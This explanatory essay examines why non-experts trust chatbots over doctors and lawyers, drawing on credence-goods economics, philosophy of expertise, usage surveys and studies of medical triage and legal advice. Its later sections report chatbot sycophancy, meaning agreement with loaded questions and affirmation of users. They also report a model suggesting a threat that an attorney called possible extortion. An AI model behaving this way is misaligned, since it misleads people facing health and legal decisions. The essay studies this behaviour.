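# When non-experts trust chatbots over professionals, and how this changes expert decisions

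## The non-expert, the expert and the chatbot

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude let people converse with a language model, and people now ask them about health, law, money and work. Many of these people also have a doctor, lawyer or adviser working on the same question, and sometimes the two answers conflict. *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill* (Davies, 2026) gives an example from criminal defence. A client facing a charge in Kansas asks a chatbot whether a court might dismiss it, and the chatbot cites a Tennessee ruling that sounds promising. Suppose the lawyer has already told the client that the charge will probably stand. The client now has two plausible answers and no training to choose between them. Davies, a defence attorney in Kansas, could choose, but only after reading the Tennessee ruling, checking whether Kansas courts follow the same rule and comparing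 the facts of the two cases.

The client here is a non-expert, meaning someone without training in the field of the question, whatever their rank or skill elsewhere. A surgeon reading a lease and a chief executive with a question about employment law are both non-experts. An expert, or professional, is someone trained in the field whose job includes giving advice or making decisions in it. Non-experts depended on experts whose judgment they could not check long before chatbots existed, and economists and philosophers had already learned a good deal about why that is difficult.

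### Services the buyer cannot judge

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson distinguished ordinary, search and experience goods. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate the three with petrol, clothes and wine. Buyers already know what petrol is like, can inspect clothes before paying, and learn about a wine by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after receiving them. Car repair is the standard example. Medical diagnosis and legal advice are also credence goods, because a patient who recovers may not know whether the treatment was necessary, and a defendant who loses may not know whether a better lawyer would have won.

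*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the example of a dishonest garage to show that what can go wrong depends on what the customer can check. If the customer cannot see the repair but pays only if the car runs afterwards, the garage will overcharge by doing a minor repair and billing for a major one. Actually doing the major repair would cost more and earn nothing extra. If the customer can ask for the replaced parts, the garage can no longer bill for work it did not do. If the major repair is more profitable, the garage will then do it even when the car doesn't need it, which is overtreatment. Undertreatment is the opposite fault, in which a customer who needs the expensive service gets the cheap one. Better checking by the customer can therefore change the form of the fraud without ending it.

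The same article cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than physicians or their relatives to undergo one of seven major operations. Doctors' families may differ from other people in health or in their feelings about surgery, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure unnecessary operations. Still, one would expect such a gap if knowledge protects patients from overtreatment.

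*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) uses a version of the model that quantifies the loss. A consumer has a big or a small problem, with equal probability, and solving it is worth 10. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and fixes either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and fixes only the small problem. If the expert always treats correctly, the service creates 10 − 6 = 4 when the problem is big and 10 − 2 = 8 when it is small, or 6 on average. If the expert has no liability and can hide which treatment the consumer received, a purely selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. Consumers foresee this, so at a price p they expect to gain 5 − p. They can get 1.6 by not seeing an expert, so with prices in whole numbers they pay at most 3. Competition pushes the price down to that level, where the consumer earns 2 on average and the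 expert 1. Their total of 3 is half of what correct treatment would create, even though consumers predicted the experts' behaviour perfectly.

Real experts behave better than the theory predicts. In Erlei's experiments, markets between humans created more value than predicted, even with no rules protecting the consumer. Outside the laboratory, institutions also help, and a patient who trusts a doctor is largely trusting them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention the Hippocratic Oath and its legal counterpart, which guard against undertreatment, and the separation of doctors from pharmacies, which keeps doctors from profiting by overprescribing.

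### Choosing between advisers who disagree

A client with a single professional has to decide how far to trust one person. The Kansas client has a harder task, close to the problem Goldman (2001) set out in *Experts*, which is whether novices, while remaining novices, can make justified judgements about which of two rival experts is more credible. The question goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley held instead that a person's bare assertion gives the hearer some reason to accept it, unless stronger reasons count against it. Goldman answers that this default trust does not help when two experts conflict, because the hearer may have some reason to believe each of them but cannot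 be entitled to believe both.

Scientists judge a colleague partly by comparing the colleague's claims with their own opinions on the subject, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls direct calibration. They can then rely on the colleagues they have come to trust when assessing others. Novices cannot start this process because they have no opinions in the field, or none firm enough to judge a claim against.

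Some evidence is still available to a novice. Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was really at the scene and how good their eyesight is. In another of Goldman's examples, a person resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears somebody describe the passing traffic and has no reason to doubt it. The person then opens their eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The descriptions may still happen to be correct, but the listener no longer has a reason to accept them. It is harder to say whether such checks also work for intellectual experts, and some philosophers think that weighing them well already takes some of the expertise that the novice lacks.

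For the Kansas client, the checks work better on the lawyer than on the chatbot. The client can look up the lawyer's licence and ask how many similar charges the lawyer has handled in that county and how they ended. The chatbot has no comparable record of Kansas cases to look up. As for the opportunity to know, the lawyer can read the police report, while the chatbot relies on its general training, whatever it retrieves and what the client thought to type.

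Goldman defines an expert as someone who has far more true beliefs, or far fewer false ones, in a field than the great majority of people, and who has a substantial body of truths that they can use to answer new questions correctly. People can have a reputation for expertise without meeting this standard. The definition doesn't require a licence, so lacking one does not disqualify a chatbot. Whether language models have beliefs is disputed, but clients care about the answers, and a chatbot whose answers in a field are reliably true does most of what such an expert does for them. How often chatbots reach that standard compared with professionals is an empirical question, and the answer varies by field and task.

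### What the chatbot adds

Cost and access explain much of the appeal. In a survey of 2,000 people by the comparison website Uswitch, 39% would consider asking AI instead of a solicitor about a legal question (Rose, 2026, *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*). As reasons for using AI in place of a professional, 43% named speed, 42% availability at any hour and 41% price. Fewer wanted to avoid embarrassment or judgement (21%) or doubted that professionals always had their interests at heart (18%), and 29% thought they could easily verify the advice. That last belief conflicts with the economics of credence goods, because someone who could easily verify legal advice would have little need for a solicitor to provide it.

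Search engines were also free and available all night. According to Erlei, a language model differs by giving an interpreted answer to whatever the consumer asks, along with reasoned advice on what to do. It can help the consumer deal with a professional, for example by weighing whether to approach one who may profit from the recommendation. It can also take the professional's place, in which case it becomes one more expert whose expertise the consumer cannot evaluate.

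The first use is valuable for a client who suspects overtreatment. A chatbot ordinarily earns nothing from the operation or the new engine, so it has no financial reason to recommend either. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that customers who can make the diagnosis themselves may face no credence problem, and chatbots seem to make this possible for everyone. Evidence from earlier technology is less encouraging. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter in which the chance to self-diagnose did not improve consumers' outcomes, although online ratings did. In a laboratory task by Schneider, Meub and Bizer, better information for consumers raised total welfare, but high-risk consumers lost money. Neither experiment involved a conversational model, so these results are only a warning.

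Chatbots' fluency makes it harder for novices to spot weak advice. People have long used clumsy writing as a rough sign of it, but a chatbot's answer reads well in every field, whether or not it is correct. Even Use.AI, a company that sells access to chatbots, has publicised a poll that points to this problem, through Cooperative Agency's *How AI is fueling the expert without expertise economy*. In the poll, 62% of respondents said AI makes complex topics easier to understand, and 44% said it makes it harder to tell who is qualified.

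### Overreliance, underreliance and how to measure them

When a chatbot and a professional disagree and one of them is right, the person can end up in four positions.

| | Person follows the chatbot | Person follows the expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Chatbot right, expert wrong** | Justified reliance on the chatbot | Underreliance |
| **Chatbot wrong, expert right** | Overreliance | Justified rejection of the chatbot |

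Overreliance means following a chatbot's wrong advice when a better source was available, and underreliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. Davies describes a court notice that arrives on a Friday evening, when the lawyer's office is closed until Monday. A person who must act on Saturday and follows a chatbot's wrong advice has made an error, but it isn't overreliance because they had no better source. If the deadline is weeks away, the same decision is overreliance. The table also leaves out disagreements in which both advisers are wrong or each is partly right, as is often the case in real disputes.

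A single case of overreliance does not prove a bad habit. Suppose that for some type of question the chatbot is right in 60 of every 100 disagreements. Somebody who always follows the chatbot will overrely 40 times, while somebody who always follows the professional will never overrely but will be wrong 60 times. A researcher who counted only overreliance would prefer the second person. Researchers also need to count how often people reject the chatbot when it is right, and to estimate how much harm each error does, because a missed filing deadline can do far more damage than an unnecessary consultation.

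The table suits questions with a yes or no answer. For quantities, researchers use the weight on advice, the share of the distance between a person's first estimate and the advice that their final estimate moves:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a dismissed worker guesses that their claim is worth $4,000, a chatbot estimates $12,000, and the worker settles on $10,000. The weight on the advice is (10,000 − 4,000) / (12,000 − 4,000) = 0.75. Ignoring the advice would give 0, adopting it would give 1, and averaging the two estimates would give 0.5. The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. It also requires an estimate made before the advice, so it can't be applied to a client who opened the chatbot before thinking about the sum.

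A weight of 0.75 measures how much the chatbot influenced the worker. Influence of the same weight can help or harm, depending on what the claim was really worth. If the claim was worth $11,000, following the chatbot cut the worker's error from $7,000 to $1,000, and moving further would have been better. If it was worth $5,000, the error grew from $1,000 to $5,000.

Giving advice a high weight can be the best policy before anyone knows the answer. If the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and neither consistently leans too high or too low, the weight on the advice that minimises the expected squared error is s²/(s² + a²), where s is the typical size of the person's error and a is that of the adviser's. A non-expert whose guesses are typically three times as far off as the chatbot's should give its advice a weight of 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. To show overreliance, a study therefore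 needs the correct answer and a better source that the person could have used, as well as a measure of how far the person moved towards the advice. To show that people favour chatbots over professionals, it also needs a comparison group that receives the same advice from a professional, as many experiments on lay trust have.

### How often clients arrive with a chatbot's answer

Most of the figures in circulation come from organisations that sell a product or represent a profession. The usual source for law is Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026). Clio sells software to law firms, including an AI product that it promotes on the same page. It reports that 24% of US adults have used AI to answer a legal question, that another 40% would consider it, and that 46% of consumers would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Only the 24% describes what people have done, and people may not act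 as they expect to. Clio's summary gives no sample size. For its *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025), Clio surveyed 1,000 US adults from a market panel, a group of people who have signed up to answer surveys. If it used a similar panel again, its respondents may be more at ease online than the general population.

A non-commercial survey found more modest use. The British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years. *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that a sixth had used a chatbot and only 6% had used a chatbot and nothing else. The rate was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64. This result is compatible with Clio's, which came from a different country and covered legal questions, a much broader category than disputes.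 The JUSTICE survey is closer to the situation in which a client has a professional to disagree with. Some users also shared anonymised conversations in which they were checking on their own lawyers. One thought it "very unprofessional" that a conveyancing solicitor had verified a building's height with Google Maps.

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 39% of the psychologists surveyed have had conversations with patients who used AI to self-diagnose. This often-quoted figure does not show how many patients do so, because a psychologist with one such patient counts the same as a psychologist with 20. If every respondent saw 30 patients and the 39% had each met a single case, the share of patients would be 1.3%. The association, which represents the profession, ran the survey in April 2026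 and got 1,242 responses, a completion rate of 6.3%. Psychologists with strong feelings about chatbots may well have been more likely to answer. The association notes that the survey misses people who consult chatbots and never see a psychologist.

The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) reports that more than 52% of "consumers" have diagnosed themselves with AI. The title refers to a survey of counselors, so it is unclear whose answers the 52% is based on. If half of all consumers had diagnosed themselves this way, one would expect far more than 39% of psychologists to have heard about it from a patient.

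However, some patients don't tell professionals that they use chatbots. The therapy platform It's Complicated surveyed 324 clients and therapy seekers and 300 therapists across Europe in 2026. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) reports that 72% of the therapists had heard at least one client mention using AI for mental health, up from 65% a year earlier, but many of the clients who used it had not told their therapist. Counts based on what professionals hear will therefore be too low, by an unknown amount.

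The boldest claims about authority come from Use.AI, a company that sells several language models in one subscription (Mealha, 2026, *Over 50% of workers say AI makes them look more experienced*). In August 2026, it announced an "expertise recession". Of its 15,428 survey respondents, 53% use AI to check a professional's explanation before deciding whether to agree, and 46% think credentials carry less weight than they used to (TechSpot, 2026, *AI is driving an "expertise recession"*). TechRadar's *AI is making people less confident in professionals* adds that 64% feel more confident challenging professional advice. Among those aged 18 to 34, 70% felt more comfortable questioning it, compared with 49% of those aged 45 and over.

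There are good reasons to treat these numbers as weak evidence. The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work*, which covers another of the company's polls, notes that Use.AI has a commercial interest in making AI use seem normal and that its press release disclosed neither the sampling method nor the margin of error. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI* drew on a nationally representative US panel and found that 57% of respondents used generative AI for any personal purpose. If Use.AI's 53% held for the same population, nearly everyone who used AI in their personal lives would be using it to check on professionals. The two surveys may differ in date and country, so the comparison doesn't refute the 53%, but a sample that overrepresented keen AI users would easily explain it. The 53% also includes people who checked and found that the professional was right.

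Self-reports have another limit, which better sampling would not fix. To place a case in the table above, a researcher needs the chatbot's answer, the professional's answer, the person's choice and a verdict on who was right, and none of these surveys reports all four. Uswitch comes closest to measuring harm. Nearly a quarter of its respondents who had turned to AI for advice said they had received wrong guidance that caused a real problem. But respondents can report only the errors they noticed, and with credence goods many errors go unnoticed. The reported results also do not include a comparable figure for harm from professionals' advice.

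The surveys show that a substantial minority of people consult chatbots on professional matters, and they suggest some influence on decisions, but they do not measure overreliance. The direction of the influence is also less clear than talk of a recession in expertise implies. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, finding that AI is more likely to lead unhappy clients not to complain than to complain. Some of those clients will have dropped hopeless complaints and others good ones, and telling which would require examining the complaints.

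## What non-experts ask and what the chatbot leaves out

A chatbot can get the relevant law or medicine right and still give bad advice, because it depends on a non-expert to describe the problem. Davies gives the example of a business owner who asks whether a late shipment lets her cancel a supply contract. The chatbot may point her to the right paragraph of the contract. But suppose that when she heard of the delay, she emailed the supplier and agreed to wait another week. The email could change the advice. A lawyer would have asked what she told the supplier, but she doesn't mention the email to the chatbot because she doesn't know it matters.

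Doctors have the same problem with patients, and they rely on the interview to solve it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the doctors' diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with their final diagnosis. Many tests of medical chatbots skip the interview because they start from a case that a clinician has already written up.

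### Models alone and people using them

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when members of the public describe medical cases to a language model. The randomised experiment, run from Oxford, had 1,298 participants in the UK. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, and each participant had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the conditions behind the choice. Three groups used a language model, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's.

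| Model | Model named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | Participant named one in the final answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using chatbots. The models alone identified the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

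The table shows two losses. The first, from over 90% to around 70%, occurred between the scenario and the conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other participants narrowed the answer with closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress. The models' advice was also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

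The second loss, from around 70% to under 34.5%, occurred after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and participants often left the correct ones out of their answers. The experiment shows that the chatbots failed to help, but the participants' behavior was closer to underreliance than to overreliance.

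The comparison probably overstates the gap somewhat. The models working alone received a complete account written by doctors, which few patients could supply. An answer also counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Neither point explains why people with a chatbot did worse at naming conditions than people without one.

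A more serious objection is that the models are old, since Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, more than two years ago. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of these researchers argues that newer versions seem to have the same problems with triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) give this some support in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*. They tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases and found that newer models were not more accurate overall. The best model, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 74% of the time. However, the researchers gave the cases straight to the models, so the test can't show whether newer ones are better at getting information out of people.

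The closest thing to a replication is *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology with 6,360 participants. It compared people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine. The trial finished in July 2025, but its results do not seem to be out yet. Bean's percentages are from 2024 and may not hold for current chatbots. Testing that would take a similar trial with a 2026 model, but a cheaper way to check whether the underlying problem persists is to look at what a newer model asks before it answers.

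### Answering before asking

Hua and colleagues did this in July 2026 with models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that open with a vague message and become more worrying as the patient adds details. In one, the patient is throwing up and suspects food poisoning. The patient later says they have a "sugar problem", skipped a shot because they weren't eating, are breathing strangely and plan to go to sleep. Together, these details suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

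In 9 of the 12 conversations (four cases with three models), the first reply gave advice on self-care before the patient had answered any questions. All three replies to the vomiting patient contained home-care advice and a list of warning signs, but no questions about chronic illness or regular medication. Every model identified the possible emergency once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so the omission was not due to a lack of medical knowledge. But a patient who felt too ill to read to the end, or who was satisfied with the advice about bland food, might never have mentioned the insulin.

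The models did better when the first message sounded alarming. When a patient wrote only that their chest hurt, all three listed emergency warning signs and asked questions. So the risk seems greatest when the patient has already settled on a harmless explanation.

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) traces the problem to training. Language models first learn to predict the most probable continuation of a text, which teaches them to extend what is there but not to detect what is missing. Developers then tune them towards answers that people prefer and find helpful. This can't be the whole explanation, since 8 of the 12 first replies in Hua's test asked at least three questions that bore on urgency, several of them in the same message as the advice. The models seem to have more trouble choosing what to ask. In *MentalHospital* (2026), a simulation of psychiatric consultations, human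 experts scored higher than the best of 12 models on interviewing (4.25 against 3.72). The best models scored higher on diagnostic rigour (3.14 against 2.54) and on expressed empathy (2.16 against 1.22), so a patient may well find the chatbot kinder but still tell it less of the information that matters.

### Questions that suggest their own answer

The way people ask also shapes the answer. Someone facing a criminal charge naturally wants to know how to get it dismissed. Davies points out that an answer to that question may include little about the evidence a prosecutor could present at trial, which the client needs to understand before turning down a plea offer.

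In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of a question affects the answer when the evidence stays the same. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment in positive and negative forms, such as whether it works or does not work. When they asked the positive question twice, the two answers drew the same conclusion from the trials in 76.2% of pairs, compared with 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. The difference is statistically significant but small. The 76.2% figure is arguably more troubling, because it means the models reached different conclusions about a quarter of the time even when the wording did not change.

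Longer conversations made the effect larger. Yun and colleagues scripted a patient who cites a friend's experience and online testimonials, asks for confirmation and then announces a decision. Agreement between paired conversations fell from 78.4% when both leaned the same way to 70.7% when they leaned in opposite directions. These models were given the trial evidence. A chatbot that searches for evidence using the patient's loaded question could be misled further, although this experiment did not test that.

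Other people's opinions can have the same effect. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, when family or friends played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases were much more likely to change, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how researchers set up the test. Chatbots can also be too cautious, as one of Hua's models was when it called a stomach pain an emergency before learning how bad it was.

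Part of this is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with the user or say what the user seems to want. Researchers measure it in different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies of agreement with false claims, support for what users did in personal conflicts, and failure to question how users framed a request for advice. Its own experiments compare a model that actively affirms the user with a neutral one that presents several perspectives. Two of the experiments also include a model that challenges the user. Without the neutral model, a difference between the affirming and challenging models could come from either one.

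The experiments closest to a dispute with one's lawyer are in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which studies conflicts between people. Participants who read sycophantic replies in a hypothetical chat were 28% less willing to take steps to repair the conflict than those who read non-sycophantic ones. In live chats the reduction was 10%, which is probably the better guide to ordinary use. An exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that the non-sycophantic advice more often encouraged people to consider the other person's point of view. These results show that the replies influenced people, but not that people relied on them too much, because repairing a conflict is not always the right choice and there was no professional's advice for comparison.

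A disagreement with a lawyer involves a technical question as well as a personal one. Suppose a driver hurt in a car accident is offered $25,000 by the other driver's insurer, and the lawyer recommends accepting it. The client could ask a chatbot, "What should I consider before accepting a $25,000 settlement for a car accident injury?" This leaves both choices open, and a reasonable answer would cover the medical bills, the strength of the evidence, the cost of a trial and how much the other side can pay. The client could instead write, "My lawyer is pushing me to take a lousy $25,000 just to close the file. Isn't that selling me out?" Here the client assumes a motive and asks the chatbot to agree. The chatbot could accurately list signs that a lawyer is settling for too little and explain how to change lawyers, without addressing whether $25,000 is a good offer.

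Suppose the client would have a 60% chance of winning $60,000 at trial. The expected award is 0.6 × $60,000 = $36,000, so the lawyer's advice looks bad. But the other driver's policy pays at most $25,000, the driver has no other money, and the client has no insurance that would cover the rest. The expected payment is therefore 0.6 × $25,000 = $15,000 before trial costs, and the lawyer is right. The client may have skimmed past the policy limit in a letter, and doesn't mention it in either version of the question. The chatbot is more likely to raise it in response to the neutral version. The most useful reply to the complaint would be to ask what reason the lawyer gave. That would also help a client whose lawyer really was settling for too little, because the lawyer's reason would then be a poor one.

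### What attorneys found in the answers

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) had attorneys examine chatbots' legal answers. The researchers started from the US rule against the unauthorised practice of law, under which people without a licence may explain the law in general, but only a lawyer may apply it to someone's situation. Whether the rule covers chatbots is unsettled, and an insurer is suing OpenAI partly over ChatGPT's alleged advice to a claimant, Graciela Dela Torre.

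The researchers collected 65 court decisions about this rule in immigration, family law, bankruptcy, foreclosure and personal injury. They turned each into a description of the person's problem followed by three requests. In one, a couple in Ohio behind on their mortgage asks which documents to file in court, then for help writing them, then which other authorities to cite. The researchers gave each case to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026, three times with the user's location and three times without, and collected 26,910 responses.

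Another language model classified 58.4% of the responses as containing legal advice, and newer chatbots gave more of it. This figure measures how often chatbots do work that courts reserve for lawyers, whether or not the advice is good. The chatbots pointed people to outside help in 81.0% of responses, but the median model's rate dropped by 12.6 percentage points after the first request, so later responses were less likely to tell users to see a lawyer.

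The evidence on quality comes from a much smaller review, in which four attorneys (one in immigration, one in foreclosure and two in personal injury) each read ten conversations. In all three areas, they found that the chatbots failed to collect facts needed for sound advice. One personal injury attorney noted that the chatbots did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries. Clients tend to mention broken bones and whatever else they think is most serious, so the attorney has to ask about the rest.

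When people asked how to stop the foreclosure sale of their home, models from four companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, suggested ways to do it, such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney thought this missed the main question, which was whether stopping the sale would help. A lawyer would first want to understand the owner's finances and find out whether there were alternatives to foreclosure. A delay might help mainly by giving the owner time to sell the house for more money.

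The attorneys also objected that the chatbots often laid out specific steps instead of explaining the client's options and their risks. Professional rules require lawyers to leave decisions about the goals of a case to the client, who needs that information to decide. One attorney found an answer "worrying in its certainty" and thought people who followed it without a lawyer would rarely succeed.

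Other omissions could directly harm users. One model suggested threatening to complain to the insurance regulator, which the reviewing attorney said might count as extortion. In immigration, the forms chatbots listed were not enough for a complete application, so the authorities might reject or deny it. Some advice described the law correctly but ignored the current risks of coming to officials' attention. In medicine, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a 2026 comparison of six chatbots on chronic cough. Their average accuracy was about 80%, but they overlooked significant clinical information in every case.

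Escher and colleagues show that recent chatbots can give advice that specialists consider dangerous, but 40 conversations are too few to show how often this happens. The attorneys did not review answers from human lawyers for comparison, and they saw the original court case, so they knew how badly each situation could turn out. A few of the reported faults come from a small DeepSeek model released in 2023. No real client acted on the answers, so the audit does not show whether anyone would rely on the bad advice.

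### Whether follow-up questions would be enough

More broadly, Escher and colleagues favour a relational view of expertise, in which it is a process between people. A lawyer draws out facts and goals that the client would not have volunteered, and interprets them using knowledge of the law and experience with earlier clients. This differs from the view that expertise is a capacity inside an individual, which others can extract, write down and measure, for instance with a bar exam. If the relational view is right, a chatbot could pass every exam and still lack much of what makes a lawyer useful.

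Chatbots could ask more questions, but the audit was a poor test of this because its three requests were fixed in advance. If a chatbot had responded to the first request with a good question, it would have received the second request instead of an answer.

People do seem willing to answer a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot that asks for context before giving health information. Across four studies with 163 participants in total, people valued the questions even when they delayed the answer by several turns, and in a blinded comparison they rated this chatbot as more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one. But the ratings didn't measure whether the advice was more accurate, and Bean's participants show that a lot can depend on a symptom nobody mentions.

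To test the content of the questions more directly, Hua and colleagues instructed the same three models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice. The models had given self-care advice before getting any answer in 9 of 12 conversations, and with the instruction they never did. In a second version of the test, another language model played the patient and revealed medical facts only when asked. In all six conversations about calf pain, the models learned about the long car ride that could have caused a blood clot. But without the instruction, only one of three found out about the vomiting patient's diabetes before the script revealed it, and with the instruction none did. Three runs are far too few to conclude that the instruction made things worse, but they show that a chatbot can ask questions first and still miss an important fact.

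This failure looks fixable. As the paper summarises it, the instruction suggested asking about age, location, severity, timing and danger signs, but not about existing illnesses, which could be added. The personal injury attorney's point about head injuries could go on a list too, which somewhat weakens the claim that such knowledge exists only between people. The foreclosure case is harder because an owner may discover only while talking through the finances that they would rather sell than keep the house, and no list can settle that. A chatbot could still help by asking what the owner wants and setting out the options, which would also answer much of the objection about the client's authority.

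Confidentiality is a different problem, because asking more questions makes it worse. The immigration attorney criticised a chatbot for asking when the user's entry document expired, whether they had overstayed a visa and whether they had ever been arrested. A lawyer might well need those facts too, but has a duty to keep them secret, and the law protects what a client tells a lawyer from disclosure to outsiders. A user who gives a chatbot the same answers has neither protection.

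## How non-experts judge the answer

Clients lack the training to judge the content of a chatbot's answer, so they decide whether to believe it by how easy it is to follow, how long and complete it looks, how sure it sounds, and whether it fits what they already thought. Some experiments on these cues hide who wrote the answer, so that only the text can make a difference. Others name the source, which is closer to ordinary life, because people who open ChatGPT know the answer comes from a chatbot.

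### Answers with no name on them

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had the language model GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians sorted the AI's answers into a high-accuracy group (56%) and a low-accuracy group (44%). In the main experiment, 96 online participants each read ten questions with one answer apiece, without knowing whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written it.

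| Participants' rating | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The high-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on validity, trustworthiness and completeness. The low-accuracy AI answers scored only slightly higher than the doctors', and the differences were not statistically significant. Willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any of the groups. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were roughly as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

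The paper's claim that this is overtrust relies on accuracy grades that are weaker evidence than they seem. An answer counted as low-accuracy even if three physicians answered "maybe" and one answered "yes." These physicians also knew they were grading an AI. When six other physicians graded the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing which was which, they found no significant difference in accuracy. If the doctors' answers were no better on average, participants who trusted both about equally were not making much of a mistake. The experiment does show that people often fail to notice problems that physicians see in an answer.

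The doctors' answers were not their best work either. Hedrih (2025, *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*) points out that doctors tend to answer questions on such forums voluntarily and probably aim to be useful rather than thorough. One doctor's reply to a football player about taping his fingers is full of typing errors, while GPT-3's is tidy. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups of answers in word count or reading ease, but reading-ease formulas don't account for typing errors. Participants rated the AI's answers easier to understand, at 4.58 and 4.48 out of 5, against 3.97 for the doctors'.

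How easy an answer is to understand is a poor guide to whether it is right. One person asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know the condition could easily mistake GPT-3's answer for a careful one.

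Legal advice produced a similar preference. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) gave people in the UK 18 short problems in traffic, planning and property law. Each problem came with one answer, written by either a specialist lawyer or GPT-4o, and participants rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on it. The 50 people who didn't know the source gave the model's advice an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. With 78 new participants, the gap was smaller but still significant, at 7.08 to 6.82. A third experiment tested whether 110 people could tell the two apart. They had a 59% chance of ranking a lawyer's text as more lawyer-like than one of the model's, compared with 50% for guessing.

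Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct. In one of their examples, a homeowner writes that the council has refused permission for a coloured metal fence and insists on plain timber. The lawyer answers that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the house is listed or stands in a conservation area or national park. GPT-4o cites two planning statutes and advises the homeowner to comply with the council. If the lawyer is right and none of the exceptions applies, a homeowner who followed GPT-4o's advice would give up a fence they were entitled to build.

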